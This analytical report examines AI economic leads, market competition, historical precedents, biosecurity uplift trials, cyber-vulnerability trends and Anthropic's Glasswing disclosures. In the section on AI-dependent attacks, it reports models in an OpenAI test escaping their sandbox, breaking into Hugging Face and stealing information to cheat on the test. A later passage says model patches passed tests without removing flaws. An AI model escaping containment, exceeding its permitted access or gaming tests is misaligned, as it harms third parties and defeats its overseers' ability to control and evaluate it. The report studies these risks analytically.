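In a much simpler version, a lead adds 30% to itself each year and copying removes 20%, so overall it grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. If copying removes 40% instead, the lead shrinks by 10% a year and halves in about seven years. The two rates alone determine whether the leader ever dominates, though the size of the original lead affects how soon.

In an essay also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports the results of 4,000 simulations. Between 40% and 60% ended with the leader earning 100 times as much from AI as the follower and still widening the gap. In 96% of those cases, AI that accelerated its own development contributed, and the gap took a median of about ten years to reach a hundredfold. In 82 simulations, the leader reached a hundredfold gap without such acceleration, nearly always by spending its income on chips, in a median of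 about 14.5 years.

The first figure is the share of the assumptions Sytsma tried that lead to economic dominance. Nobody knows which assumptions are true, so it doesn't mean that dominance has roughly even odds. The model also has only two economies, assumes AI can replace human labor perfectly, and leaves out alliances and war. Its most useful result is the qualitative one that a leader that keeps reinvesting in chips can widen its lead even if rivals can copy its AI models fairly easily.

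In the simulations, when the income gap had reached fivefold, slowing the leader's research and limiting its expansion prevented permanent dominance in over 90% of the cases driven by accumulated investment, but in only 12% of those driven by an intelligence explosion. The simulations also suggest that weaker measures that begin earlier are more effective than stronger ones that begin later.

### Competition between AI companies

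A monopolist can raise its prices without losing many customers. In 2025 and 2026, the makers of closed models generally lowered theirs. Falling prices alone don't rule out a monopoly, because the cost of running a model was also falling. But the price data from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that these companies accepted thinner profit margins too. The leader on Epoch AI's index also kept changing, so neither Google nor OpenAI stayed ahead long enough to shut the other out.

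Evidence on whether customers switch to cheaper models is weaker. AISI's tests showed that an open-weight model can do some of the same work far more cheaply. Yet Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models. Anthropic competes with the makers of the Chinese models and gave no market shares to support this. If it is right, price and test scores don't fully explain what businesses buy. Closed models may do better on businesses' own work, as CAISI found they did on a private software test. Businesses may also have reasons that don't depend on a lead in performance, such as distrust of Chinese suppliers or the cost of switching.

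Switching costs can protect a company after its lead has gone. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for an AI system, and a rival offers an equally good one for $60,000. Moving the hospital's records, retraining its staff and testing the new system would cost $150,000. The savings would take almost four years to cover that, so the hospital may keep its current system, especially if it expects both to be obsolete by then. A programmer who uses a model through a simple interface might be able to switch in an afternoon, so lock-in should be much stronger in some parts of the market than in others.

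Economies of scale can have the same effect. If two companies each spend $1 billion training equally good models, the one with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while the one with 10 million has to recover $100. The smaller company can't match the larger one's prices without losing money, even though its model is just as good.

Falling costs help new companies enter the market, but only below the frontier. If the same training run costs $100 million a year later, a newcomer with 10 million customers has to recover only $10 from each, but its model is a year old. That model is good enough for a customer with a fixed need, such as sorting invoices, though it may not be for an investment fund whose competitors use the best model available. The distinction between absolute and relative capability therefore applies to customers too, and a company with a small lead is most likely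 to keep those who compete with one another.

Control of chips may last longer than any of these advantages. The Austrian international affairs institute oiip finds near-monopolies at every layer of the AI supply chain, even though open models catch up with the frontier within months. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. If these forecasts are right, the gap in chips is widening while the gap in models stays about the same. The Modern War Institute counts more than 4,000 American data centers and about 400 Chinese ones, though it thinks this advantage is less decisive than it looks.

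Most of the companies that control chips don't have the best models. Nvidia designs the chips, but it depends on manufacturers and equipment makers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An AI developer that pulled ahead of its rivals would still have to buy from these companies, and they could sell to its rivals or charge it more. A developer that also secured most of the chip supply would be much harder to challenge, even if several competitors had equally good models.

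### Historical leads

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. That lead was longer than any that Epoch AI, CAISI or AISI has measured in AI, and no other weapon matched the bomb, but the United States didn't use it to stop the Soviet program. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders didn't want to start another war and thought the public wouldn't tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. Soviet spies also shortened the lead by stealing designs, as spies might steal a model's weights.

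This case shows that a government can decline to use an advantage, but not that the advantage was too small. A different government might have used it. The comparison with AI is also weak because atomic bombs didn't help their makers do research, whereas an AI lead could grow while a cautious government spent years deciding what to do with it.

Britain tried much harder to keep its lead in industrial machinery. It restricted the emigration of skilled workers until the 1820s and the export of many machines until 1843, but people still carried the technology abroad. Sytsma thinks Britain lost its lead because copying was stronger than the forces that would have sustained it. The restrictions resemble today's controls on chips and secrecy about algorithms. However, British machines needed workers to run them and engineers to improve them, and both could move to other countries. AI that did the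 work of both would remove one of the main ways technology has spread. Britain's lead also lasted for decades, long enough to give it great power over other countries.

Russia used a temporary military lead to gain lasting control of territory. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that its territory grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than the peoples it conquered. It kept most of that land through several changes of regime, even after its weapons were no longer superior. A country with a lead in AI might gain lasting control of minerals, energy or positions in space in the same way. But Russia had about three and a half centuries to expand, mostly against opponents who couldn't quickly obtain weapons as good as its own. A country a few months ahead in AI would have to take these resources from rivals with nearly the same technology,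 some of which have nuclear weapons.

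## Whether cheap access has led to more harm

In the worked example, any model that scored 90 could help a novice carry out a dangerous task. If this holds for real models, novices with a good enough model should succeed at tasks they used to fail, and harm should rise once such models are cheap. Researchers have tested the first prediction in uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with AI than with the tools they had before. The only evidence on the second is records of attacks and repairs, which are harder to interpret.

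### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biosecurity questions to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some could use several AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from the first half of 2025. The others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, and AI made the odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

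On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it. Experts without AI scored 31%. About 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, so the developers' control over their models did little to hold these novices back.

The study was only partly randomized. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI, typically on one programming-based task each. The other ten alternated between the two conditions. The largest gain in the study came on a randomized design exercise, where the average score was 78% with AI and 17% without. The only case of no gain was also randomized, a long virology problem on which the average was 53% with AI and 58% without. Everyone working on that problem had received the most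 important scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this left little for the models to add. If so, much of a model's value to a novice may lie in finding the right source.

AISI obtained a similar result for written plans, according to the think tank CSIS's guide *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The odds of writing a feasible virology protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for people with the internet alone. Participants only had to write the protocol, not carry it out.

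### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modeled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety filters were off, so refusals are unlikely to have affected the result much.

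Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). AI did help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a larger share of people reach the step in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

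Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

The two studies used models of about the same age but produced very different results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A model can supply the knowledge needed to answer a question correctly, but keeping cells alive for weeks also takes practice.

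### What a null result with older models can show

The laboratory trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence against a modest one. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis of all five tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the range still included no effect.

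The result also applies only to the models available at the time. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to an essay by one of its senior authors, published by METR (2026). The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, so evidence of this quality will usually arrive after newer models have overtaken the ones studied.

By December 2026, the models in the trial were roughly a year and a half old, and free models had probably passed them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on a July 2026 version of the pathogen test. All 13 scored from 48% to 61%, above the expert reference score of 31%. The 2025 models in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 41% when they answered alone, though this comparison is rough because the questions may have changed between versions.

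A null result becomes less reassuring as models improve. If the models of 2025 had clearly enabled novices to finish the work, that would still be a warning, because there would be little reason to expect today's models to be less useful. An earlier null result has already become less reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most a mild improvement, too small to be statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues later measured large gains with the models of 2025, although on different tasks.

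The trial may also have made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. But they studied only novices. A trained biologist might get more from the same model, because an expert knows what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer.

### Trials with newer models

Two more recent studies tested whether AI helps people write attack plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unnamed frontier model before its release, and others used ordinary internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

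To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both among people who started from scratch with AI and among people who used AI to revise a plan they had already written. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard, and biological plans improved least. After the developers changed the model's training and filters, it no longer exceeded the limits. A model that greatly helped beginners but did little for people who already had a plan would fail this strict standard, which may be one reason the biology result looks different from AISI's.

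Reflection AI ran a much smaller study with current open-weight models. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's combined points.

The data cannot establish the company's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because no group worked with the internet alone for comparison. The median score is also a poor guide to misuse, which may require only one successful person. The Kimi user who scored 56 might have been lucky, unusually able or especially good at using the model, and a study of 20 people is too small to tell which.

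| Study | Models | Participants | Comparison | Main result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | First half of 2025 | 57 | Internet only | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 153 | Internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | Unnamed, before release | 527 across four fields | Internet search | No material improvement in plans |
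| Reflection AI | Open-weight models of 2026 | 20 | One model against another | Median score of zero in both groups |

These trials compare people who have a model with people who don't, which helps estimate *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. They don't measure how price affects the number of people who try. If AI raised *s* 1.4-fold and cheaper access gave ten times as many people the capability, expected harm would rise 14-fold. Most of that increase would come from the growth in the number of people, which no trial has tested.

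### More flaws, and more flaws exploited

Cheap AI should affect cybercrime sooner than biological weapons. As CSIS explains, hackers don't need a laboratory, and developers train models heavily on code, where results are easy to check.

By mid-November, organizations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's November report *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

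VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, attributes most of the surge in recorded flaws to AI, but that doesn't establish that AI caused the increase in exploited ones. If attackers had been able to use only 700 flaws a year, the share of recorded flaws that were exploited would have fallen to about 0.7% as the total doubled. The share stayed the same, so either attackers became more productive, perhaps with AI, or they already had spare capacity and used the larger supply. The count doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't measure damage, since one flaw might let criminals into a single company or into ten thousand.

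People found many of the additional flaws while looking for flaws to fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 of the year's recorded flaws, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Attackers are known to have exploited two of them, compared with about six expected at the average rate. The difference could be chance, or it could reflect Anthropic's practice of telling developers about a flaw before publishing it. In those two cases, the record shows that a defender's AI found the flaw, but it doesn't show that the attackers used AI.

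### When AI is necessary to an attack

The clearest 2026 example of an intrusion that depended on AI came from an internal hacking test at OpenAI, not from a criminal. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in the test had escaped their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face. CSIS reports that the models took information that helped them cheat on the test. No human hacker was directing them, so the intrusion could not have happened without AI.

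The Hugging Face incident shows that frontier models can break into a real company's systems, which AISI's tests can't establish because they use simulated networks without active defenders. It wasn't misuse as defined here, since nobody intended to harm Hugging Face, and it didn't result from cheap access, since the models belonged to a leading developer.

Other uses of AI are incidental. A criminal who asks a model to write one deceptive email could probably have written it without help. This distinction is less clear for large campaigns. In an essay in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan expects AI to let criminals personalize such messages automatically and use hundreds or thousands of agents at once to search for weaknesses. If a criminal could write 20 convincing emails a day alone but 20,000 with a model, the campaign would depend on AI even though the criminal could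 have written any one of the emails without it.

The evidence that open-weight models can support attacks is much stronger than the evidence that criminals have relied on them. For example, researchers at Epoch AI carried out the GLM-5.3 attacks on Firefox. Criminal use would be hard to count because developers can search their records for customers who misuse a closed model, but have no records of what people do with a model on their own computers. Lists of exploited flaws identify the software that attackers broke into, but not the tools they used.

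It is also early to look for an effect. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only in November, so most of the year's attacks happened before anyone could download a model that good.

### What Project Glasswing has repaired

Project Glasswing tests the argument that defenders can use a temporary lead to prepare. Anthropic and its partners began using Mythos to search for software flaws months before any open-weight model could match it. Anthropic also looks for flaws in open-source software and reports them to the maintainers.

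Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on its disclosure dashboard. Openwall (2026), a security website, preserved the May figures, so they can be compared with November's.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

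The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled in five months, but the number still unfixed tripled. The effort needed to find flaws has fallen much faster than the effort needed to fix them.

VulnCheck is more critical. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, alongside 1,654 marked as duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total but only 15 fixes to the ledger.

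Part of the dispute is about which record to use. In VulnCheck's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had already noticed that the dashboard listed 421 fixes in September when the ledger showed 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed another 208 flaws over the next two months, rather than 15. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two accounts in *Glasswing* and judged that some of VulnCheck's criticism is sound, but some relies on a reading that Anthropic's numbers don't support. Most of the reported flaws have no recorded fix by either count, since the share fixed is about 12% by Anthropic's and 4% by VulnCheck's.

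VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which makes the result look worse than it is. Most of the findings are candidates that no person has checked and no maintainer has received. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic says this human review is what limits the pace. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) also described a shortage of people to check its models' findings.

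Some of the flaws awaiting repair may not need it. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

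The open-source figures also leave out some of the most successful repairs. Cornelißen points out that the ledger excludes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. SecurityPal (2026) notes that Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one Firefox release, more than ten times as many as its previous tools had caught. Unpaid volunteers maintain much open-source software, so the same model gave much more protection to organizations that already had the staff to act on its findings.

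AI can't yet take over the repairs without close supervision. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws under varying conditions. Few of either model's repairs succeeded completely. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests without removing the underlying problem. Some repairs also changed how the program behaved.

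An unfixed flaw is dangerous only if an attacker also finds it. Garrity found 18 cases in which someone had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so other people find some of the same flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap helps the defender, but not if the defender leaves the flaw unfixed for six months.

Outsiders disagree about how long Glasswing has delayed attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also complained that Anthropic had released too little detail to explain why so few flaws had been fixed. If he is right about the model, attackers with other tools might have found the same flaws from the start, and withholding Mythos delayed them less than the adaptation buffer would suggest.

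### The other barriers

CSIS compares a dangerous act to a gate at the top of a ladder. Everyone starts with some rungs, such as money, training, equipment or official authority, and AI adds a few more. The added rungs may be enough for a state laboratory to reach the gate, but a novice using the same model may still lack most of the ladder.

In an invented example, someone planning a biological attack has a 10% chance of obtaining the materials, a 7% chance of completing the laboratory work and a 50% chance of avoiding detection. The chance of getting through all three stages is 0.35%. If AI doubled the chance of completing the laboratory work, the total would rise to 0.7%. If AI made the laboratory work certain to succeed, the total would still be only 5%, because the other two barriers would remain. This is why a very capable model can leave the overall risk fairly low, and why governments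 can reduce that risk through measures that don't involve AI.

Governments can strengthen the material barrier more easily than any other. In 2023 the United States introduced a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, but CSIS reports that an update due in August 2025 remains unfinished. The material barrier to nuclear weapons is especially strong, because someone who learns from AI how to enrich uranium still has to obtain the uranium.

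Hackers face fewer of these barriers. They need no controlled materials, and investigators often struggle to identify them. In a Brookings essay, Qi Haotian lists difficulty of attribution among several factors that make AI assistance seriously dangerous. He thinks the worst risks come from combinations of factors, such as AI design tools in a poorly supervised laboratory. On this view, the same cheap model could do much more harm in a country that enforces its rules poorly than in one that enforces them well.

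Cheaper AI does not by itself give anyone a reason to attack. The trials can't measure intent, because researchers recruited volunteers and told them what to do. If very few people want to cause mass death, giving many more people the ability to do so may lead to few attempts. Many more people already have a motive for profitable crimes such as theft and extortion, so cheaper tools should have a larger effect on those crimes.

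### A sharp threshold or a gradual rise

The number of successful attacks can rise gradually as models improve, even if each attacker must cross a fixed threshold to succeed. Suppose a task requires 100 points of skill and resources, and would-be attackers start with anywhere from 0 to 100, spread evenly. A model that adds 10 points allows 10% of them to succeed, and one that adds 20 allows 20%.

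If everyone instead starts with between 20 and 40 points, nobody succeeds until a model adds 60 points, and everyone succeeds once it adds 80. The total then stays at zero through years of progress before rising abruptly. The shape of the rise therefore depends on how far people start from the requirement and how close their starting points are to each other.

The cyber evidence fits a gradual rise in harm better than a sudden one, though it doesn't establish that cheap AI was the cause. The number of exploited flaws doubled in a year when models became much better at hacking, but the share of flaws exploited did not jump. Criminals also differ greatly in skill, as in the first example, so new tools would help some of them before others.

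The biology trials show a gradual improvement in what novices know and how far they get, but no clear rise in the number who finish. The second example would produce the same pattern for a while, with AI moving people closer to a threshold that most had not reached. Alternatively, the remaining obstacle may be manual skill, which written advice can't supply. The results so far fit both explanations, so they don't rule out a sharp increase later.

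In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters and experts associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate fits the idea that other barriers would still stop most attempts, but it is a judgment rather than an observation. The same group had expected AI to help more in the 2025 trial than it did.

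Repeating the laboratory trial with new models, perhaps twice a year as the METR essay proposes, could show whether novices are approaching such a threshold. Counting attacks would take too long, because even if the yearly chance of a biological attack rose from 1% to 5%, there would still be a 95% chance of a year without one.
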